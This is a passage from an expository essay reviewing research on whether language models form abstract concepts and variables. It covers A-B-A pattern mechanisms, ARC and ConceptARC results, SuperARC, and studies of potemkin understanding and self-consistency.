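### Variables and the A-B-A pattern

One way to look for symbols is to look for variables. In the rule "all A are B", A is a variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything of the right kind. To apply the rule to Socrates, a system has to keep track that A currently stands for Socrates, which is called variable binding. Constantin's statements with "all" require it, and so does the rule "copy the number", which Marcus's networks failed to apply to odd numbers.

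Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how the open model Llama3-70B completes simple patterns such as this one:

- cat, door, cat
- lamp, seven, lamp
- green, fork, …

The next word should be "green", because each row has the form A-B-A. The researchers picked the words at random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The model gave the right answer 95% of the time.

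They traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, compare the words in a row. At the second "cat", they attend to the first "cat" and pick up mainly its position, not the word itself. The model now has a representation of "same as the first item", which serves as the variable A. In an A-B-B row such as "cat, door, door", they would attend to the second item instead.
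2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, look at how the complete rows ended. Both ended in A, so they predict A again.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the late layers, find the word that A stands for in the unfinished row, which is "green".

To test whether heads in the first two groups carry variables or just words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

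- cat, door, cat; green, fork, …
- door, cat, cat; fork, green, …

The complete row ends in "cat" in both prompts, and the right answer to both is "green". But the final "cat" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. The researchers copied the heads' output from the second prompt into the first. If the output represented only the words "cat" or "green", this should make no difference. If it represented the variable B, the model should now favour "fork", the B of the unfinished row. They measured the effect as

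s = [z′(fork) − z′(green)] − [z(fork) − z(green)]

where z is the model's score for a word before the copying and z′ is its score afterwards. If "green" led by 5 before and by 2 after, s would be 3. A fairly small number of heads had clear effects, in the layers where the researchers expected them.

They then disabled heads to see whether the model needed them. For each of the three groups, the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero as they disabled the heads with the largest effects. When they instead disabled the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same drop. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it uses the heads least likely to matter. Disabling random heads, as Pinier and colleagues did, would have been a stricter test. Still, the results are strong evidence that the model relies on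 all three groups for this task.

The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two groups still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this might explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two measures had a correlation of 0.82). Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors depend on the format of the examples, so the model might not use the same variable when the pattern appears in a different format.

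### Why networks develop variables

Marcus and others had argued that networks would need built-in machinery for handling symbols. Nobody designed Llama3-70B to have symbol abstraction heads, but its architecture might have made them easy to learn. Li and Webb (2026) investigated this possibility in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on A-B-A and A-B-B patterns.

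To measure whether a network used variables, they took the average activity for A and for B at the third word of the example, and swapped one for the other. The flip rate is how often this changed the network's answer to the one the opposite rule would give. It depended heavily on how varied the training data was:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 2 rules, 50 words | 0% |
| 2 rules, 100 words | 5% |
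| 10 rules, 100 words | 95% |
| 2 rules, 500 or more words | close to 100% |

The networks with 100 words and two rules had learned to answer correctly, but apparently through a shortcut based on the particular words. In another test, each word in the training data always played the same role, either A or B. Networks with a small vocabulary did well with these roles but failed when Li and Webb reversed them. Varied data makes such shortcuts less useful, which favors learning the rule. With much longer training, even the networks with small vocabularies developed variables.

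Architecture mattered much less. A plain network with no attention had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to reach its best accuracy.

This may help explain the failures on SCAN, where the networks saw only a handful of verbs, so learning what to do with each one separately worked well enough. It also suggests that Marcus was too pessimistic about broadening the training data as a remedy, at least for simple rules like these.

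However, Li and Webb's transformers reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but applied the rule to the new row without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. It is still unclear what leads large models to develop those other two kinds of head.

### Approximate symbols

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports symbolic structure in a wide range of models. It nevertheless argues against a conclusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn could draw, that networks which develop variables by themselves have simply become classical symbol systems.

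The structure it describes is based on tensor product representations, a way of storing which thing plays which role. Suppose a network represents "cup" as (2, 1) and "bowl" as (1, 3). Adding these gives (3, 4) whichever is inside the other. To avoid losing this information, the network can combine each thing f with a role r before adding:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a grid. If the role of being inside is (1, 0) and the role of containing is (0, 1), the two thoughts become:

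| | Inside | Containing |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is inside the bowl | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| The bowl is inside the cup | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |

The networks' representations reuse the same parts in different places, which approximates the kind of structure Fodor and Pylyshyn said thought must have, but does not match it exactly. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* therefore takes the middle position that symbols play a central role in how networks work, but networks do not implement symbol systems exactly.

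I find this more plausible than either side of the original dilemma, and it may also describe people better than the classical theory does. In the MLC experiment, a model that followed the rules exactly except for random lapses predicted people's answers less accurately than the MLC network did. But a symbolic model with human biases added did about as well as the network, so people's errors don't rule out a symbolic account.

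### Combining spatial concepts

A-B-A patterns are a very simple test of combination. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) tested ordinary concepts of direction, distance and topology (whether one place borders or lies within another). They asked eight small language models about 506 electoral wards in British cities. Some questions involved one concept, such as "Is X west of Y?", and others combined two or three, such as "Is X west of Y and bordering Y?"

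The models did poorly even on the basic task. Without writing out any reasoning, they got between 48% and 56% of yes/no questions right, when guessing would give 50%. The best model correctly answered both a question and its opposite 25.7% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The smallest model did so only 0.6% of the time, which suggests that it gave the same answer to nearly every question.

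Multiple-choice questions with three options were easier, and Llama-3.1-8B got 71.7% of them right. Writing out reasoning first made all eight models more consistent on yes/no questions and less consistent on multiple-choice ones.

Radouane and colleagues looked at combined questions for which a model had answered every part correctly, so that they could separate failure to combine the parts from not knowing them. The smallest gap they report on yes/no questions is 13%, for one of the Mistral models, so even that model sometimes failed to combine parts it had answered correctly.

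Surprisingly, the models generally did better on combined questions than on single ones, though this does not necessarily mean they were good at combining concepts. Few wards border Y, so a model that can identify those that do can often pick the right option for "west of Y and bordering Y" without using direction.

Some distance errors reflected different definitions of "close". The researchers counted wards as close if they were at most 47.76 km apart, but did not give the models this limit. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to yes/no questions fitted a limit of about 17 km, and scoring them by that limit raised its accuracy by 7.6 percentage points to 70.0%.

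In a further test, the researchers put the definition in the prompt, together with the wards' coordinates, the distance between them and the direction from one to the other. A model could then answer a question about distance by applying a general rule, that two places are close if they are no more than 47.76 km apart, to the distance given. Yet accuracy on yes/no questions mostly stayed around 50%. Neither ignorance of British geography nor a different idea of "close" can explain this. But these models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about whether the much larger models of 2026 would fail in the same way.

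## Inferring an abstract rule and applying it to new cases

Radouane and colleagues put their definition of "close" in the prompt, so their models only had to apply it. Often nobody states the rule, and a learner must first work it out from a few cases. The best-known test of this ability is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019.

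### A small ARC puzzle

Each puzzle, or task, begins with a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then has to apply the same rule to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use up to ten colours.

Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe an easy task that still works when cut down to a very small size. Here 0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red, 4 yellow and 7 orange, and there are two demonstrations:

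```
0 0 0       4 0 4
0 2 0   →   0 2 0
0 0 0       4 0 4

0 0 0       0 7 0
0 1 0   →   7 1 7
0 0 0       0 7 0
```

The test grid is:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 2 0 0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

A solver might start with the idea that a red cell turns the corners of the grid yellow. That fits the first demonstration, but the corners of the test grid are a long way from some of the coloured cells. A more natural rule is that a red cell gets yellow neighbours diagonally, and a blue cell gets orange neighbours above, below and on either side. The answer is then:

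```
4 0 4 0 0 7 0
0 2 0 0 7 1 7
4 0 4 0 0 7 0
```

Another rule gives the same answer. Nonzero even numbers get 4s diagonally, and odd numbers get 7s on the four sides. This rule fits both demonstrations, but it has nothing to do with colour, so a person looking at coloured squares is unlikely to think of it.

### Why Chollet designed it this way

Chollet thought that AI systems had become very good at particular tasks, such as playing Go, but needed huge amounts of training and did well only in situations like those in their training. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) summarises his three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar kind, such as new photographs of cats. Broad generalisation extends to situations that the system's creator could not have foreseen, and extreme generalisation extends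 to unknown tasks in unknown domains. ARC tests for more than local generalisation by giving each task its own rule.

Any such test has to assume some knowledge. Chollet tried to assume only what people have from very early in life, such as the ideas of objects, goals, numbers and basic geometry. These overlap with the ingredients that Lake and colleagues listed. This makes the comparison between people and machines fairer, because knowing law or history doesn't help. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that the tasks also assume that a simple rule is better than a complicated one that fits equally well. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, as in Tenenbaum's number game.

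People do fairly well on ARC tasks. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 tasks from ARC's training set to 260 people, who solved about 90% of them in a supervised experiment and about 80% in an online one. They had three attempts at each task and were told after each whether they were right. On ARC's public evaluation tasks, people average only 64%. Often, many of the participants in Ahn and colleagues' study who got a task wrong gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that they had inferred a definite rule other than the intended one.

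### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The original ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1. According to Favole and colleagues, the leading entries from 2020 to 2022 used no neural networks and searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2023, competitors had their first success with transformers, which they trained further on each task's demonstrations before having them produce an answer. In the 2024 competition, the best score on the hidden tasks rose from 33% to 55.5%, below the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize.

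Chollet and colleagues then tested a preview version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on a separate set of 100 tasks. It solved 76% of them at its low-effort setting and 88% at its high-effort setting, and Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. Reasoning models have since outscored people on ARC-AGI-1, and the leading ones now solve nearly all of its tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of tasks in the same format. In one task, part of the grid is a legend that pairs each colour with a number of holes. The solver has to work out what the legend means, then give each grey shape the colour that matches its number of holes, or remove the shape if there is no match. Berman's program, in which a language model writes and revises candidate rules in English, solved 79.6% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 29.4% of ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved about 23% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at medium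 effort. Both ARC-AGI-2 scores come from older models and understate what the leading models can now do.

None of these scores reveals whether a model relied on rules about colours and objects or on rules about odd and even numbers.

### The rules behind the right answers

Beger and colleagues tried to find out which rules models use by asking the models to state them. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style tasks from 2023. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, for a total of 480 test cases.

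They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with the grids as text and as images, and with and without the ability to run Python code. Each model had one attempt and had to state its rule along with its grid. The researchers compared the models with people from an earlier study, who had seen the grids as images. At medium reasoning effort, the percentages of correct grids were:

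| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

Some of these differences have little to do with reasoning. Claude's 60.2% rises to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format also count.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand:

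- A **correct-intended** rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the task was about.
- A **correct-unintended** rule fits the demonstrations in some other way.
- An **incorrect** rule does not fit the demonstrations.

In one task, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects from the grid. A person wrote exactly that, and Claude's rule was equivalent. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, using the digit for their colour to break ties, and removing the first two in the list. This happened to fit the demonstrations, so it was correct-unintended, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which was incorrect because it did not fit all the demonstrations.

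An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another task, the solver had to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude got the correct output by looking for the least common colours and choosing the one with the second-smallest digit, or the only one if there was just one.

The table shows the rules that accompanied correct grids, as percentages. The models were working with text and Python.

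| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% of people's. Without Python, o3's share was 31.6%. With Python, o3 produced both the right grid and the intended rule on

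0.756 × 0.727 ≈ 55%

of all test cases. Its accuracy of 75.6% therefore overstates its command of the intended concepts by about 20 percentage points.

The comparison with people is less certain. Nearly a fifth of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these people had missed the intended concept, the share of people's correct grids that relied on an unintended rule would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, but the real gap may be smaller than the figures of 27% and 7% suggest. People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers. But people were looking at pictures and the models were reading digits, so some difference in vocabulary was likely. Beger and colleagues accept that people who had to work from digits might use some of the same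 shortcuts.

A model's stated rule may not describe how it solved the task, but the researchers found that the grid it produced matched the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. The rules were not very stable, however. When each model tried 48 test cases three times, its rule received the same classification every time in only about 55% of cases, so a model that finds the intended rule once may miss it on the next attempt.

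Shortcuts were most common in tasks about overlapping shapes, such as identifying the shape at the bottom of a stack. In these tasks, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended. Claude once chose the shape that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the ones below, but it would fail if the top shape were a thin ring.

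### When the grids are images

Models did far worse with images, but they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so accuracy in this setting understates their grasp of the concepts. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases and produced the right grid in 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude.

Many of the mistakes were visual, such as misjudging the size of the grid, placing an object slightly off or confusing the colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in about half of o3's responses and 77% of Gemini's. Using Python helped o3 a great deal, probably because it let the model analyse the image with ready-made vision software.

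Still, poor vision also made it harder for o3 to find the rule. Across all its answers, including those with wrong grids, o3 stated the intended rule in about 57% of cases with text and 40% with images. The tasks were the same, so in many cases it could find the rule in one format but not in the other.

### Replacing the digits

The performance gap between text and images reflects both how well a model sees the grid and how well it finds the rule. In a smaller experiment, Beger and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the grids as text and replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. This is a version of Constantin's test for a concept.

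Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks fell from 79% to 65% when punctuation marks replaced the usual digits in the grids. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 23% to 15%. The researchers think the model had trained on ARC tasks and become too dependent on the digits. The symbols may also have been harder for it to process, since it had probably seen far fewer grids made of punctuation marks.

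Either way, part of the original score depended on the digits. But GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when the grids used punctuation marks, for which rules about odd and even numbers are useless. Most of its success on that benchmark must therefore have come from something more general. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary, and it covers only one model.

### A hundred tasks for each concept

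ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it, and three test grids are too few to tell whether a model can apply a rule reliably. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore wrote a program that generates new tasks from three components:

1. A layout places objects on the grid, for example a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells inside and around it.
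2. A selector picks some of them, such as the red cells inside the rectangle.
3. An action changes what the selector picked, for example by turning it green.

Together these make a task about "inside and outside". A selector for objects above a reference object would make the task about "above and below" instead. The researchers generated 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts, with three demonstrations and ten test grids per task. They checked all 1,600 tasks by hand, and an independent annotator identified the intended concept in 96.75% of them.

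They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that others could reproduce the results. The best was Qwen3.5-27B, with an average accuracy of 63.48%, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.0% and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.41%. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy varied widely between concepts:

| Concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Centre | 83.3% |
| Extend to boundary | 80.7% |
| Above and below | 73.4% |
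| Inside and outside | 58.0% |
| Order | 40.3% |
| Same and different | 36.3% |
| Count | 33.3% |

The model was good at locating things and much worse at comparing or counting them. The counting result may partly reflect the answer format. In the new tasks, the solver shows the number as stripes drawn over the original grid, whereas ConceptARC tasks usually require a separate bar. On ConceptARC's counting tasks, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%.

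The models were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93.21% of tasks, but all ten in only 23.17%. If it had either known the rule for a task and applied it perfectly or never got a grid right, both figures would equal its average accuracy of about 63%. If each grid had been a separate gamble with a 63.48% chance of success, the share of tasks with all ten correct would be

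0.6348¹⁰ ≈ 1%

The model was somewhere between these extremes. It may have inferred rules that covered only some of the test grids, or it may have had the right rule and made mistakes applying it. Because every cell has to be right, a model that knew the rule but got one cell in a thousand wrong would complete 82% of 200-cell grids correctly, and all ten grids in only about 14% of tasks. The 23.17% result is therefore good evidence that the model is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the concepts.

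Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small image network from scratch on the new tasks. With three demonstrations per task, it got 17.6% of the test grids right and solved all ten test grids in 2% of tasks. With 24 demonstrations, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten in 58.3% of tasks, which is better than any of the language models. The comparison is not fair, because the language models had only three demonstrations. Still, a network with just 18 million parameters can learn many of these rules if it sees enough examples.

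### How models group the tasks

A model might solve two "inside and outside" tasks without representing what they have in common. To look for shared concepts, Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity at the end of the third demonstration, when it had enough information to infer the rule. For each task, they averaged the activity over eight different sets of demonstrations.

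They then compared each task with two others, one that shared a property with it and one that did not, and checked which was closer in the model's representation. If the property made no difference, the task that shared it would be closer 50% of the time. In the early layers, the model grouped tasks mainly by layout. At layer 39, where the grouping by action was strongest, the results were:

| Shared property | How often the task that shared it was closer |
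|---|---|
| Action, such as recolouring or removing | 73.4% |
| Concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Selector | 57.7% |

Tasks with the same action might be grouped together just because they look alike, so the researchers repeated the test with pairs of comparison tasks that had the same type of layout and were similar in visual properties such as grid size, colours and the number of changed cells. With the strictest matching, the figure for actions fell only to 71.6%. Using these visual properties in place of the model's activity gave 60.0%, which suggests that the model's grouping reflects more than the visual properties they measured.

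The model seems to organise the tasks by the operation they require, and much less by the spatial concept that determines where to apply it. In an "inside and outside" task, that concept belongs mostly to the selector, which had the weakest effect. This does not show that the model lacks the concept "inside", because it may represent containment while it processes individual cells and keep mainly the operation in its summary at the end of the demonstrations.

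The small image network has a similar structure that is easier to see. One of its clusters consists of tasks that expand the edges of objects. Within this cluster, the tasks that expand objects inside a region are separate from those that expand objects outside it. So the network distinguishes "inside" from "outside", but as a subdivision of edge expansion.

Nobody has yet shown that the models use these groupings to solve the tasks. Mondorf and colleagues suggest moving a task's representation towards another cluster to see whether the model then performs the other operation. Gurnee and colleagues did a similar experiment when they swapped "spider" for "ant".

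### Abstraction as compression

SuperARC, a test that Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, treats abstraction as compression and uses no human concepts. They argue that a good scientific theory replaces many observations with a few equations, which can then predict new observations. The mathematical version of this idea is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols.

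They gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. For the sequence 0101010101, a correct answer could be:

- a real formula, such as "repeat 01 five times"
- a list of positions, such as "put a 1 in places 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10"
- a copy, such as "print 0101010101"

The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of sequences that the model reproduced with a formula, a list of positions and a copy. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well those answers compress the sequences.

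GPT-4.5 scored highest of the language models, at 0.042 with δ₂ = 0.419. It gave a correct list of positions for every sequence. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 all scored 0. The researchers' own method scored 1, but they also used it to estimate complexity for the scoring, and they acknowledge that it excels by design.

They conclude that the newest models have become worse at abstraction, but the zeros are hard to interpret. A score of 0 means that a model reproduced none of the 100 sequences, even by copying. GPT-5.2 can certainly copy a short string of digits, so it may have tried to find real formulas and got them wrong. That scores lower than copying every sequence without looking for a pattern. Several weaker models copied every sequence and scored between 0.007 and 0.008. Copying is also the best possible answer for a sequence that has no pattern.

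Models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The researchers attribute this to memorisation and rank models only on binary sequences. Memorisation is a reasonable worry, but excluding the whole-number sequences also removes the cases where a model could use mathematical concepts it already has. Overall, SuperARC is weak evidence about whether current models can abstract.

### Rules that people would not use

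In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil, who led the work on SuperARC, raises the broader objection that ARC requires a system to behave like a human, which is not necessarily the same as being intelligent. By this reasoning, a rule may be a good abstraction even if no person would think of it. Zenil also says in the interview that language models are capable of some very basic abstract reasoning, a more generous view than the SuperARC scores might suggest.

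Beger and colleagues partly agree. They regard unintended rules as different from the ones people would use, but not wrong, and they accept that such rules can help in science, for example in finding new patterns in proteins. But they think human concepts matter when a system has to work with people and explain its reasoning to them.

Some of the rules the researchers classified as unintended are quite abstract. In one "inside and outside" task, Gemini had to remove certain magenta cells. Its rule was to remove a magenta cell if it touched a black area that extended to the edge of the grid. This is close to a definition of "outside", since an area is outside a closed shape if a path can reach the edge from it without crossing the shape. The rule would work for shapes of any size, anywhere on the grid. It would not help anyone understand non-spatial uses of "inside", such as a file being inside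 a folder, but most drawings of circles and dots would not help with that either.

Gemini's rule for removing the top and bottom objects, by contrast, depends on the digit assigned to each colour, so it would stop working if the colours were numbered differently. Unintended rules are therefore better judged by whether they still work after changes that should not matter, such as new colours, sizes or symbols. By this standard, some of the rules that Beger and colleagues classified as unintended are sound and others are shortcuts, and the 27% figure for o3 includes both.

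Researchers could check whether a model has learned the intended concept or a coincidental pattern by testing each rule on new grids that keep the concept but break the coincidence. A generator like the one by Mondorf and colleagues could produce many such grids. This test would be most useful on the leading models of late 2026, because none of these studies includes them. The detailed analysis of rules covers three models from 2025. GPT-5.2 appears only in the experiment with symbols and in SuperARC, and only open-weight models have been tested on the 1,600 new tasks. The leading models' near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 could come from better concepts, better shortcuts or more practice on ARC tasks.

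## Explaining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The model explained it clearly and correctly. When they asked it to write text in this scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. Asked whether the words rhymed, it answered correctly that they did not.

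Nobody would expect this from a person who had explained the scheme so well. The researchers call it potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. The problem extends beyond poetry because much of the evidence about what language models understand comes from exams written for people.

### Why exams work for people

An exam covers only a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is enough to test people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the mistake.

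To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, a person who gets every question in the keystone right must have the correct concept.

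Suppose people only ever misunderstood haikus in two ways, by expecting 5-8-5 syllables or by accepting any three-line poem. A 5-8-5 poem about traffic would then be a keystone by itself, since only people with the correct concept would reject it. But a model that had learned that haikus are short poems about nature would also reject the traffic poem and pass the test, then accept a 4-9-4 poem about autumn leaves. The autumn poem is what the researchers call a potemkin, a case that the model gets wrong despite having passed the keystone.

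An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if people share any misunderstandings the model might have. High scores on the exam cannot show that this condition is met.

### Measuring the gap

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, on the assumption that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. They chose 32 concepts, of which 12 were literary techniques, 9 came from game theory and 11 were psychological biases. Seven models had four tasks:

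- **Define** the concept.
- **Classify** an example by saying whether it is a true instance of the concept.
- **Generate** an instance that meets extra conditions, such as a theme or a particular word.
- **Edit** an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept or stops being one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on the other tasks, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers double this share, because guessing would get half the answers right.

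| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

GPT-4o's rate of 0.53 for classification does not mean that it got more than half of the examples wrong. If it had classified 200 examples, it would have made 53 mistakes:

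2 × 53/200 = 0.53

The doubling makes sense if a model either knows an answer or guesses. If GPT-4o guessed on 106 of the 200 examples, or 53%, it would get about half of those wrong, which is 53 mistakes. But if its mistakes came from a definite but wrong idea of the concept, the doubled figure would not measure how often it guessed. The models' share of wrong answers was lowest on classification, at about 27.5% compared with 40% for the other two tasks, although the doubling makes classification look like the hardest task in the table.

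### Criticisms of the measure

The keystone assumption may be wrong about people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions and typical problems to pass exams without understanding the subject. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding, since a student who can state the quadratic formula may not know how to use it. They therefore tried a stricter keystone that required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

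That is a good reply to the worry that definitions are too easy, but it doesn't show how often people would fail the same tasks. The researchers give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, which is much weaker evidence than scores from people answering the same questions. Some of the tasks are hard, such as one that requires a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). Many people who could define Pareto optimality would get this wrong on their first attempt.

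Some failures may also have little to do with the concept. Models read tokens, which do not correspond to syllables or sounds, so a model might know what a haiku is and still miscount its syllables. Similarly, the models given grid puzzles as images sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid. The examples of psychological biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and an answer was marked correct if it matched that of at least two of three psychologists. Experts can disagree about such posts, so some of the answers marked wrong are probably defensible.

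The figures for generation are also imprecise because each model produced only one response per concept. GPT-4o's rate of 0.38 has a standard error of 0.09, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.56.

These criticisms cast doubt on whether the gap is as large as the potemkin rates suggest and whether it is unique to machines. They do less to weaken the practical conclusion that a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that it could use the concept. If students also memorise definitions, definitions are a poor test of understanding for students as well as models.

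### Generating an example and then judging it

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the person who always expects 5-8-5, or it might have no single idea of it, as GPT-4o's rejection of its own rhymes suggests. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether its output was an instance of the concept. Their score is the rate of disagreement, doubled so that 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself 32% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09.

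The researchers then applied the idea to a general knowledge test. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and mark its own answers. In one example, Claude knew that people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, since they share great-great-grandparents, but then marked this answer wrong. The marking error still counts because a judge who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. Across nine models, the doubled error rate was 0.62. The researchers consider this a lower bound because it misses wrong answers that the model marks as right.

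In June 2026, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, reported a larger study of this kind. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts with twelve kinds of test. They corrected the rate of agreement C for the rate p that chance would produce:

C_adj = (C − p) / (1 − p)

A model that agrees with itself 90% of the time on yes/no questions scores (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

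The models were usually consistent about simple examples. When they judged valid examples of a concept that they had produced themselves, they scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.67 for invalid examples and 0.60 for lists of examples. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on invalid examples, far worse than chance, so it must often have accepted examples that it had produced as invalid.

Other tests were harder. In one, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then solve the new question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.31. When models had to support a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then assess it, the average was −0.08, about the same as chance. Some of the disagreement may come from badly written questions, because a model is right to choose a correct option if the rewritten question still contains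 one. Writing such a question is also a failure, but not necessarily a failure to understand the concept.

Consistency was also a poor guide to reliability. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared it with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.1 in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept.

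With only ten models, this is fairly weak evidence that consistency and mistakes go together in general. The effect also shrank substantially when the researchers left out the test on incomplete reasoning, and they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. But a model could plausibly be consistent and wrong, just as the person who expects 5-8-5 would approve every haiku they wrote.

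### The dispute over Centaur

In these tests, the model supplies the definition or example itself. The dispute over a model called Centaur is about whether it uses the instructions people give it.

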